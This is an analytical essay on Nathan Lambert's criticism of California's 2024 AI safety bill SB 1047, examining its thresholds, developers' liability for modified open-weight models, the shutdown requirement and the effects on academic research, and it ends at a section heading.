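# Nathan Lambert's critique of California's SB 1047 and its effects on open-weight models

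## What SB 1047 would have required and what Lambert wrote about it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, supported the bill, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also criticised it. He argued that the bill would make organisations warier of publishing their models, and that it should have regulated the products people build from models instead of the models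 themselves.

The dispute centers on how much control a developer keeps over a model after publishing it. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can filter users' requests, change the model or withdraw it at any time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it or change the copies on other people's machines. *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, points out that a company like Meta can add guardrails to a model but cannot stop others from removing them by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on additional data.

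### The bill that reached the governor

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model would have been covered if its training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. Once computing became cheaper than that, a developer could exceed the compute threshold without exceeding the cost threshold, so coverage would have depended increasingly on the cost threshold. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also have produced a covered model and taken on a developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute thresholds each year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The $100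 million threshold would have remained, rising with inflation.

According to 80,000 Hours, no model met the bill's test in August 2024, when its podcast interviewed Nathan Calvin. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and had helped shape the text. He said the largest models with known training compute had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold, and he expected the first models of the next generation in 2025. The best estimates he had seen of the training cost of Meta's Llama 405B, an open-weight model, were well under $100 million.

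The duties aimed at one class of outcome, which the bill called critical harm. It covered:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for;
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
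- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Most everyday misuse of language models fell far below its threshold for harm.

Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and tampering, be able to shut down the copies under the developer's own control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the company's protections, its tests for critical harm, how those tests dealt with later modifications of the model, and when the company would shut the model down. It would also have had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the Attorney General would have received the full one on request.

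Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill forbade release. These rules made no exception for open weights and also applied to "covered model derivatives", which were copies of the model, either unmodified or modified in ways the bill listed.

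From January 2026 an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement for the Attorney General. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them. The listed incidents included the theft, escape or "inadvertent release" of weights, where this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but not deliberate publication. Other clauses would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

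The Attorney General would have enforced the bill and could have sued for damages, an injunction or a fine. The main fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's threshold. A court would have asked whether the developer took reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. It would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

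Supporters considered these requirements modest. They argued that the bill would write into law what most developers had already promised voluntarily, to the White House in 2023 and at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Calvin guessed that compliance would add less than 10% to the cost of training. This is a sponsor's estimate, based on conversations with people who know the work, but the bill's duties don't make it look absurd for a company already spending $100 million.

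### From February to August 2024

Lambert's main essay discusses an earlier version of the bill than the one the legislature finally passed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions after the bill's introduction on 7 February. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, and Assembly committees approved it on 18 June and 2 July, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). A new version appeared on 3 July and the next on 19 August. Lambert published on 17 July, so the latest text available to him was the 3 July version. After further amendments on 22 August, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval the next day.

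Wiener amended the bill substantially in August. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, reports that he did so in response to industry advice, and that the amendments removed the penalty for perjury and a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis from 18 June, the bill at that point required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill required reasonable care instead. It also set a minimum cost of $10 million for the fine-tuning that creates a new covered model, where the June text had set none. These changes favoured developers, but the final bill also brought the start of compulsory outside audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

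The August amendments partly addressed at least one of Lambert's complaints, that "unelected officials" would decide which models developers had to report to them. Under the amended bill, developers would have reported to the Attorney General, whom Californians elect. But appointed officials would still have set the compute threshold from 2027, so about half of the complaint applies to the amended bill too.

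### Lambert's texts and their central principle

Lambert first discussed the bill on the Retort podcast, some time after the Senate vote in May, when he and his co-host, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, spent about fourteen minutes on it in an episode on AI policy. On 27 June he published *Interviewing Dean Ball on AI policy* in Interconnects, an interview with the writer of the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Its chapter list includes the bill's origins, its evolution and its effect on fine-tuning. Lambert's main statement on the bill is his Interconnects essay of 17 July, *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*. He returned to the subject in an essay after the veto and in a policy outlook after the November election.

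The July essay repeats a passage from the interview in which Ball guesses, without giving evidence about individual votes, that many senators who voted yes had barely looked at the bill and were obliging a powerful colleague. He adds that California's legislature has a history of passing bills, sometimes unanimously, that the governor then vetoes. Lambert takes this as a sign that the process is flawed. The governor later vetoed SB 1047, as Ball had hinted he might.

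In the July essay, Lambert says he does not plan to cover the bill's specifics and wants to capture a cultural moment in the regulation of AI. He does pass on two criticisms that others had made on behalf of open models. The first, which he calls simple, is that small developers cannot afford compliance and large ones can. This is weak, at least as a claim about direct costs, because the bill has a $100 million floor, and Lambert himself calls the addition of that floor "much more reasonable" than the original compute threshold alone. The second, which he calls impactful, is that a developer who releases weights would be liable in some manner for what others do with modified copies, and would therefore hesitate to release them.

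Both rest on the essay's main principle, which is that lawmakers should regulate developers only for "known harms native to the model" and otherwise regulate the systems that deploy it. By a system, Lambert means a finished product such as ChatGPT, which he describes as a core model with many other models around it. He argues that a company selling a complicated system can define "a model" to suit its needs, whereas people who work with open weights have only the model and would have to rebuild their tools and infrastructure around the law. He also expects that closed systems have caused most of the harm from language models so far, which would make it unfair to put the burden on open ones. He gives no figures for this, though it is plausible for 2024, if only because closed products had most of the users. However, his claim concerns ordinary harms, and the bill was about catastrophes that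 had not happened.

Lambert and the bill's drafters disagree mainly over that word "known". The Assembly committee described the bill's targets as models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist", so a rule confined to known harms could not have covered them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Calvin argued that a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late, and that a duty of care suits an uncertain risk because a developer whose model does no harm has nothing to pay. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the duties cost something even if the risks are unreal. Calvin compared that cost to insurance on a house. The comparison works for the cost of testing, which is small. It works less well for the loss Lambert has in mind, a model that nobody releases, because that loss falls mostly on people outside the company and can't be measured as a percentage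 of the training budget.

"Native" is harder to pin down, and Lambert does not define it. The nearest example in his essay is private data. He fears that a badly made model could act as a search engine for sensitive information, a flaw that every copy of the weights would share. He leaves open whether an ability to help with a cyberattack is native in the same way. It arguably is, since that ability is also in the weights. Once the weights are public, the person who deploys the system may be the person the rule is supposed to stop.

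Lambert also argued that anything that slowed American open models would favour China, where Alibaba, DeepSeek and others were already releasing them steadily. Calvin found this argument odd coming from people who want to publish the most powerful systems in a form that China can use. His objection is fair for some opponents of the bill, but it mostly doesn't apply to Lambert, who worried less about the top models than about who supplies the many smaller ones that everyone else builds on.

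### What Lambert would regulate instead

Lambert noticed that critics of AI bills seldom say what they would prefer, and he offered a list. It starts from one by Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, who wanted to outlaw nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standardise watermarks for generated content and fund more safety research. Lambert's own version has four parts:

- action against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual deepfakes, at the level of models, data and distribution;
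- watermarks for human content, on the ground that AI content will be too plentiful to mark reliably;
- privacy law that compels companies to delete personal data and store it safely;
- public investment in giving researchers access to the most advanced models, so that the labs do not choose who gets in.

A reader commented on the Interconnects essay that rules on deepfakes, watermarks and the right to be forgotten all seem impossible to enforce on someone who has the model's weights rather than uses it through a company's interface. The reader asked whether Lambert meant to enforce them only on end users.

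The reader's objection is good, but it applies to some items more than others. It doesn't apply to watermarks, because Lambert proposes marking what humans make, which requires nothing of whoever runs a model. It partly applies to deepfakes. Nobody can stop a person from generating them at home with downloaded weights, but a law can still regulate the social media companies that spread them, which is one of the levels Lambert names. Researcher access is mainly a matter for closed labs. On privacy, the reader is right. Lambert's advice to clean up the data early makes sense because a company can delete a person's records before training, but no deletion order can remove them from weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

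None of the four deals with the harms that SB 1047 was about, except perhaps researcher access, which might help outsiders to find them.

### Anthropic's position

To show how isolated the bill's supporters were, Lambert wrote that even Anthropic, the AI company with perhaps the strongest reputation for caution, had "stepped back from this ledge". He cited a June podcast interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it was too early for this kind of regulation and that the industry should first agree on responsible scaling policies, which tie a company's safety measures to what its models can do.

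Calvin gave a different account on 19 August. Anthropic had sent a letter offering to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and many people read this as opposition. Calvin said the company was formally neutral and was not lobbying against the bill. One of its worries was whether California could build a competent new regulator, and he granted that this concern had some merit. He said the legislature had made a good fraction of the changes Anthropic wanted, some in altered form. He hoped the company would support the bill but did not count on it.

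Calvin worked for a sponsor of the bill and had reason to present Anthropic as a likely supporter. But his account is more specific than Lambert's, and it fits the record, since the Frontier Model Division was dropped from the bill in August. Lambert's phrase "stepped back" fairly summarizes what Amodei said in June about timing, but it goes too far as a description of Anthropic's stance on the bill. It suggests that the company had once backed SB 1047 and then withdrew its support, and there is no evidence of that in the essay.

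## Liability for harm done with modified copies of an open model

In his July essay, Lambert passes on two criticisms of SB 1047, one about compliance costs and one about liability for modified copies. Both imply that there would be fewer open models, but for different reasons.

### Compliance costs

In his Interconnects essay, Lambert calls the cost argument a common refrain against technology regulation. The argument assumes that compliance costs about the same for companies of any size, that small developers of open models would have to comply, and that large companies could absorb the expense and end up with fewer competitors.

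The bill's $100 million threshold refutes the middle assumption. A company that spends that much on computing for a single training run is not small, and only the legislature could have lowered the figure. The law firm Orrick (2024), summarising the July text, thought the bill unlikely to affect most businesses that develop or use AI.

The bill was weaker on fine-tuning. Under the June and July texts, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became a developer, whatever the cost. At 10^18 operations per dollar, this would cost $30 million. But computing gets cheaper, and after a thirtyfold fall in price, a company could have taken on all of a developer's duties by spending $1 million. Starting in 2027, the agency could also have lowered the compute threshold.

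Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that, under the August amendments, anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations, and no agency could change that figure. The amendments also made clear that only a person's own fine-tuning counts, so someone who downloaded an open model would not have inherited the total from earlier fine-tuning, which they may not know.

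The trade association Chamber of Progress made almost the opposite complaint in June. It told the Assembly committee that the bill was too lenient on models built on existing ones, so companies would build on the incumbents' models and fewer newcomers would train their own. The association was also concerned about competition, but it thought the burden on the people Lambert speaks for was too light. Its argument does not hold for newcomers who train a model for less than the bill's $100 million threshold, because they have no burden either.

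So the cost argument is wrong about who would have had to comply. Small developers could still have lost out indirectly if liability had led the companies whose models they build on to stop publishing them.

### How the bill came to cover other people's copies

Nobody disputes that a developer who publishes weights cannot control what happens to them. According to the liability argument, the law would make the developer answer for harm done with modified copies, the developer cannot predict what the modifications will bring out, and a company that cannot estimate its liability will avoid it by not publishing the weights. A company that keeps its weights can sell access to an equally capable model and still refuse to let a customer fine-tune it.

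Whether the law would have made the developer responsible for modified copies depends on the version of the bill. The 5 June text exempted "derivative models" from most duties. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. The original developer still had to hold a model back if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use a derivative of it to cause a critical harm.

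The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw a loophole in the exemption that would let a company train a model, copy it to other hardware, and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative. The committee's amendments closed the loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives, including copies made by other people.

The same amendments replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. This changed little for a model trained with 10^26 operations, since the new threshold is 30 percent of that. But it is only 3 percent of 10^27, so responsibility for a model that large would have passed to the fine-tuner after much less fine-tuning. Foley & Lardner (2024), another law firm, likewise wrote that under the July text, copies fine-tuned with less than the fixed amount were still derivatives.

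The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that much fine-tuning. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. According to OpenAI's guidance, 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which is about one part in 65 million. The comparison supports Lambert's side of the argument because it shows how much people can change a model before they get near the bill's threshold. It does not show that so little fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous, since a change in behaviour is far from a new ability to build weapons. The committee responded by letting the state revise the threshold later.

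The final text keeps the developer responsible for other people's copies. The California Legislature included the words "controlled by the developer" in the duties on cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reports, so those duties do not extend to copies on strangers' machines. It left the words out of the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives do not cause or materially enable critical harm, and out of the duty to take reasonable care that the actions of derivatives can be traced back to them "to the extent reasonably possible". Lambert's statement that developers would be liable "in some manner" for derivatives was therefore right about both the July text and the final one, although the form of that liability changed in August.

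### What August changed

One change replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care. Under the June text, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, so the old standard was less severe than some critics feared. But assurance is a promise about how the model will turn out, while reasonable care describes how the developer behaves. This difference is important for open models because a company can test the weights properly before publishing them, but can't promise much about what thousands of strangers will do with them.

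The final text also added the requirement of actual harm or an imminent threat for a fine. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could seek a fine for a violation that had hurt nobody. An injury or loss much smaller than a critical harm would have been enough under the final rule, although the blogger Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* wrongly limited fines to violations that cause or materially enable a critical harm. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred, but Calvin noted that California courts grant these only against a threat of irreparable injury.

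A further amendment excluded from "critical harm" any harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to what the software could do. As an example, Calvin said the original developer would not be liable if a malicious actor could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the supporters' side, predicted that judges would ask whether the actor could have caused the harm anyway.

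This protects an open developer less than it seems to, because hardly anyone who wants to misuse a $100 million model could have trained one. A developer could more realistically argue that the actor could have downloaded a similar model from someone else. But the bill's exclusion for publicly available information did not count what other covered models or their derivatives could supply, so a developer could not have invoked it by pointing to a rival's covered model. The general rule on causation might still have helped, but the first company to publish a model with some new dangerous ability would have had the weakest defence.

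A developer also could not have used its licence to avoid liability, because the bill would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to someone else in exchange for access to the product. Open licences usually disclaim the developer's liability, but such a disclaimer would not have protected the developer in a suit by the Attorney General. Courts would have had to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably, for instance by publishing through a shell company, and this would have frustrated recovery.

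### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a model and then publishes the weights. One user spends $50,000 on fine-tuning the model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Another company spends $15 million on fine-tuning the model into its own product, using 4 × 10^25 operations.

The second company has passed both thresholds, so its version is a new covered model and the company takes on a developer's duties. Under the 5 June text, its version would still have been a derivative, because at the same price per operation its fine-tuning comes to 7.5 percent of the original training, well below 25 percent. The final rule moves most of the responsibility to the company that did the fine-tuning. The original developer keeps some, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another, dangerous covered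 model.

The user with $50,000 would have had no duties under the bill, though criminal law and ordinary negligence law would still have applied. If the stripped model had helped someone cause a critical harm, the Attorney General would have examined whether the original developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could hardly have said that it had not foreseen the change, because the bill's definition of post-training modifications includes the removal of safeguards, and the protocol had to describe how the company's tests assessed such modifications. A company that tested the model only with its refusals in place would have had a weak defence. A company that also tested a stripped version, and published the model after finding that it added nothing dangerous to what was already public, would have had a good defence, even if that finding later proved wrong.

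If the court found a violation that led to harm, the original developer could be fined up to 10 percent of $200 million, or $20 million, and up to 30 percent, or $60 million, for a later violation. The second company would face the same percentages for its own violations, but the text does not make clear which training costs they apply to. If only the fine-tuning counts, the limits are $1.5 million and $4.5 million. If the original training counts too, they are $21.5 million and $64.5 million.

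Both companies' main worry would have been damages, punitive damages and legal costs, which the bill allowed in addition to fines and did not cap. A cyberattack without mass casualties counted as a critical harm only if it did at least $500 million of damage, which is 25 times the original developer's maximum first fine.

### An oddity in the final definition

The bill's final wording counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the user's $50,000 version is neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so the duties about derivatives do not apply to it. If a dollar bought 10^18 operations, the definition would cover only copies whose fine-tuning used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. If a dollar bought 3 × 10^18 operations, it would cover no fine-tuned copies.

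Supporters cannot have meant this, since the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and Calvin, in discussing bad actors, assumes that the original developer may be held responsible for what they make. Lawyers' summaries of the bill do little to clarify the clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats it without comment. The legal blog Inside Global Tech gives 3 × 10^25 operations as a minimum for fine-tuned derivatives, although in the bill it is a maximum.

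The drafters probably put the $10 million condition in both definitions by mistake, when it belonged in only one. A defendant would certainly have raised this, but it would have been a weak defense, because the bill also prohibited releasing the original model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model itself would materially enable a critical harm. Weights that become dangerous after $50,000 of work arguably pose that risk. And a copy whose refusals were removed by a method other than fine-tuning would have counted as a derivative under a separate clause, which had no minimum cost.

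### Would the risk have stopped anyone from publishing?

Supporters replied that developers already owed this duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised the state's Civil Code as making people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* concluded that the bill only clarified existing liability.

The claim that SB 1047 only clarified existing liability is about half right. Someone injured with the help of a model whose safeguards had been removed could already have sued its original developer for negligence. But the developer could have argued that a stranger's deliberate crime was the real cause, which often works when the crime was hard to foresee. SB 1047 would have made that defence much harder, since it would have required developers to plan for such modifications in writing. It would also have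 gone beyond clarification by adding fines, a state official to pursue them, and a ban on release that applied before anyone was hurt, though these may be good additions.

Another reply was that the bill covered no existing model. This is a good answer to anyone who thought the bill would take current open models away. It does not answer Lambert, whose claim was limited to open models above the threshold, none of which existed yet.

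The critics' best rejoinder was that the bill left developers uncertain about their liability. In comments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June, the California Chamber of Commerce called the requirements vague and said developers would face significant liability for failing to foresee and block other people's misuse. "Reasonable care" is more familiar than "reasonable assurance", but it is not much more precise. Under the bill, the factors that a court would weigh were "relevant but not conclusive", so no set of steps guaranteed that a developer would avoid liability. The supporters' summary presented this as freedom for developers to choose their own methods. A company's lawyers might have thought that only a court could settle whether the company had done enough, years later and after a disaster.

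Closed developers would have faced the same vague standard, but they charge for access to their models. A company that gives its weights away earns little from them directly and cannot correct a mistake after release. Even a small chance of a very large judgment could outweigh what the company gains by publishing.

Still, a vague legal standard alone does not stop companies from releasing models. Meta released Llama 405B under ordinary negligence law, which is no more precise. The combination of a vague standard, a public enforcer, and models powerful enough to make a catastrophe plausible would have been new. How much this combination would have deterred anyone is a guess, and Lambert offers no evidence, such as a developer who said it would hold a model back.

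Lambert's prediction is most convincing for the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model and give it away. The August amendments that Calvin listed under "open source" did little to help them. The $10 million floor protected people who fine-tune, but if anything it increased the number of modified copies for which only the original developer could be held liable. The move to reasonable care, the limits on fines and the rule on causation helped these companies more. After those changes, a developer who tested an open model carefully and found no serious danger had much less to fear than Lambert suggests.

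A developer whose tests found a serious danger in a closed model could have added filters, watched for misuse and perhaps released the model anyway. With an open model, safeguards that a user could remove for $50,000 would have counted for little, and the bill would probably have forbidden publication. Lambert was right that the bill restricted open models more in this case. But his own principle supports him least here, because a danger that tests have found is known and arguably native to the model.

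## The shutdown requirement and academic research

Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". Critics called this the kill switch and argued that nobody can switch off weights on other people's machines, so the duty would either ban open release or scare people away from building on open models. Lambert does not make this argument in his July essay or in his policy outlook after the November election.

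SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models. The developer chose the conditions for a shutdown and described them in its safety protocol. When carrying one out, it had to consider whether stopping the model would disrupt critical infrastructure. Whether the requirement affected open models depended on which copies a "full shutdown" included, and the legislature rewrote that definition several times.

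### How the wording changed

While the bill was in the Senate, it defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, this could mean that the developer had to be able to stop every copy, since every copy is in some person's possession. Scott Alexander quoted this wording in a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* and called it "a little ambiguous". He added that the magazine Asterisk had asked Wiener's office, which confirmed the reading more favourable to open models.

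The 5 June text replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. That wording still covered copies that strangers ran on a cloud company's machines. A second clause excluded models that the licensor had licensed without discretion or separate negotiation, as with an ordinary open licence that anyone can accept. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" in comments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed. The criticism was fair, since a reader has to know how open licences work to understand the clause's purpose.

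The committee rewrote the definition, and Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing, according to CalMatters's transcript. The new version, which LegiScan dates to 20 June, listed the training of a covered model, the model itself, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee told the open-source community to "rest easy" and explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself.

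The phrase "a covered model" was still ambiguous, because on its own it could mean the model wherever it ran. But the same text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy downloaded by someone else fell under the last item and was exempt because the developer did not control it. The California Legislature removed the ambiguity in the final text by also limiting covered models to those "controlled by a developer". It made this change after 20 June, most likely in the version of 3 July or 19 August.

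### Li's objection and the replies

On 6 August, Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, brought the kill-switch argument to a wide audience in *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (Li, 2024). She wrote that the bill required every model above a certain threshold to include a mechanism for shutting it down at any time. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on programs they had downloaded if they feared that these "will be deleted", and that this would devastate the open-source community. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited the article when she opposed the bill.

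Like Li, the startup incubator Y Combinator had criticized the requirement, calling it a "de facto ban on open-source AI development" in June, as GZERO Media reported. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open AI development, objected that developers lose control of a model once someone else downloads it. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted the Alliance's statement on 19 August, but the statement describes an early version of the bill. In it, the Alliance objected to a rule covering models of "similar performance", which was already gone from the 5 June text.

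Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Li's claim about open models was false. He said the shutdown clause was the only part of the bill that treated open and closed models differently, and that it favoured open ones. Yoshua Bengio made the same correction in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place. He wrote that the drafters had limited the duty to models under the developer's control so that open developers could comply. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also told Li in his open letter *Dear Fei-Fei* that the requirement stopped applying once a model left its developer's control.

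They were right, since the limit on derivatives had been in the bill for more than six weeks when Li's article appeared. Her fear of deletion had slightly more basis. Before the August amendments, the bill listed deletion of a model and its weights among the orders a court could make. Calvin notes in an overview of those amendments that they removed this provision. But the order would have bound only the person responsible for the violation, and only after harm or an imminent threat. It could have stopped a developer from offering the weights, but it would not have deleted copies held by anyone else.

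Fear of a shutdown is a reason to prefer open weights, because a product built on a closed model stops working when the developer turns the model off, while a downloaded copy keeps running.

The complaint continued after the bill was amended. While the bill awaited the governor's decision, the law professor Mark Lemley said in an interview, published as Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, that open developers could not track changes to their code or ensure that an "off switch" works. He granted that the amendments had reduced the harm. The final bill did not require an off switch in copies that other people held, so only his point about tracking still applied, and it concerned the separate duty to make a derivative's actions traceable.

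One could also object that the clause was too weak, because it exempted the copies that nobody can recall. Alexander answered that companies would not be allowed to publish a model with proven, very dangerous capabilities. That is a fair answer, but it means that protection against dangerous open models depended entirely on the tests before release. Bengio wrote "We can never go back", giving the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of use.

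### Companies that rent out computing

The bill put a separate shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters, and this one could apply to open models. A cluster counted if its machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

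Under the June text, the cluster operator had to be able to shut down resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. The final text extended this to resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control", whether or not those models were covered. So if a company downloaded an open model and ran it on such a cluster, the operator would have had to be able to shut it down, even though the model's developer could not.

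This would have affected few people. The duty applied only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and a university lab or a startup renting a few machines would have used far less. Cloud companies can also already cut off customers, because they own the machines. The bill did not specify when an operator had to use the capability. The maximum fine for a first violation was $50,000, and it could be imposed even if no harm occurred.

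Li and the AI Alliance objected to a shutdown switch inside the model. A customer large enough to trigger the rule might instead have worried that the state would pressure the cloud company.

### Would a university have trained a covered model?

Li also predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She conceded that academic models were then below the bill's threshold, but argued that they would exceed it if the country shifted investment from private to public research. She described the threshold as a certain amount of computing or a cost of $100 million, although a newly trained model had to exceed both. Marcus replied that she had not made clear how much of the bill applied only above $100 million. His reply is a little unfair, since she gave the figure, but it does answer her claim about "little tech".

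A university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing for one model to fall under the shutdown requirement. Lambert's Interconnects article *Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook* suggests this was unlikely. He had heard several estimates that the federal government could mobilise only "low billions of dollars" for AI resources without a substantial intervention, and he wanted to spread the money among many researchers. If the total were $2 billion, a single model at the bill's threshold would take 5 percent of it. An ordinary university department could not spend that much on one model, though a national project might.

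The bill might not have applied to public universities. It defined a developer as a "person", and its list of persons ended with "any other nongovernmental organization", so the University of California, a state institution, could have argued that it was not on the list. Stanford, where Li works, is private and could not have made that argument. A company that trained a model with a public university would still have had its own duties under the bill.

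The bill's June version posed a more practical problem for researchers because it required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform prices. It let cluster operators give academics free or discounted access, but the committee's summary mentions no such exception for companies selling access to a model. The final text dropped the pricing rules.

### Research on weights that companies release

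Academics had more reason to worry about other people's models than about their own. Li pointed out that computer science students study open-weight models, and asked how universities would train the next generation without them. Researchers need the weights to examine a model's internal workings or change it freely, and a company's paid interface usually doesn't provide them.

Lambert made the same point after the election, in a warning about state legislation in general. "Academia has a huge exposure risk", he wrote, if "sloppy legislation" hindered open models or partially open ones like Llama. He mentioned SB 1047, a Colorado bill and a recent Texas bill, and expected a few more within a year. He did not explain how SB 1047 would have hindered Llama or measure how much academic work uses it.

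Academics do depend on open models, but the bill threatened their access to only some of them. Existing weights would have stayed available, and Calvin expected the best open model costing less than $100 million to keep improving every year. Academics would have lost access only to larger models that companies withheld because of the liability rules. Many of them could not have done much with such a model anyway. Lambert himself says that academic labs cannot scale up as fast as the big technology companies.

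The loss would have been most serious for research on the largest models, including research on their safety. The bill required detailed test records, but an outsider can't repeat a test without access to the model, and access to a closed model requires the company's permission. So if the bill had discouraged open release, it would have made the largest models harder to check independently, unless auditors or public researchers got access another way.

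### Academics for and against

The Berkeley professors Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia headed the list of signatories to an *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill. The list had 228 entries by mid-September 2024. The letter claimed that the bill would stifle open-source AI development and discourage investment and small businesses, and that the bill was not "grounded in evidence". It offered no evidence of its own and did not discuss any of the bill's clauses.

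Only about 20 entries in the letter's list of signatories give a university affiliation, and these include students. The academics included Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun of New York University, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist. Most of the other signatories are founders, executives, engineers and investors. At least four people are listed twice.

Some signatories added comments, which contain more about research than the letter does. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the open development of models, which he called essential for AI research, including work on safety. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia, came closest to Lambert's argument, writing that open developers rely on models that big organisations have already trained, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organisations to publish weights. William Wang of the University of California,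 Santa Barbara, warned that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes. It is hard to find a basis for this in the bill, which did not require the university to spend anything on compliance. He may have had the planned public computing cluster in mind.

Many academics supported the bill. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the sponsors' count of more than 70 academic researchers in favour, including Bengio and Hinton. Calvin also named the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The sponsors' count is more than three times the number of academics on the veto letter, but both sides were collecting names for a campaign, so the comparison is weak evidence of what academics in general thought. Some academics also had other interests, and Kohler (2024) noted in *All Eyes on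 Sacramento* that Li was reportedly developing an AI startup.

### Public computing for researchers

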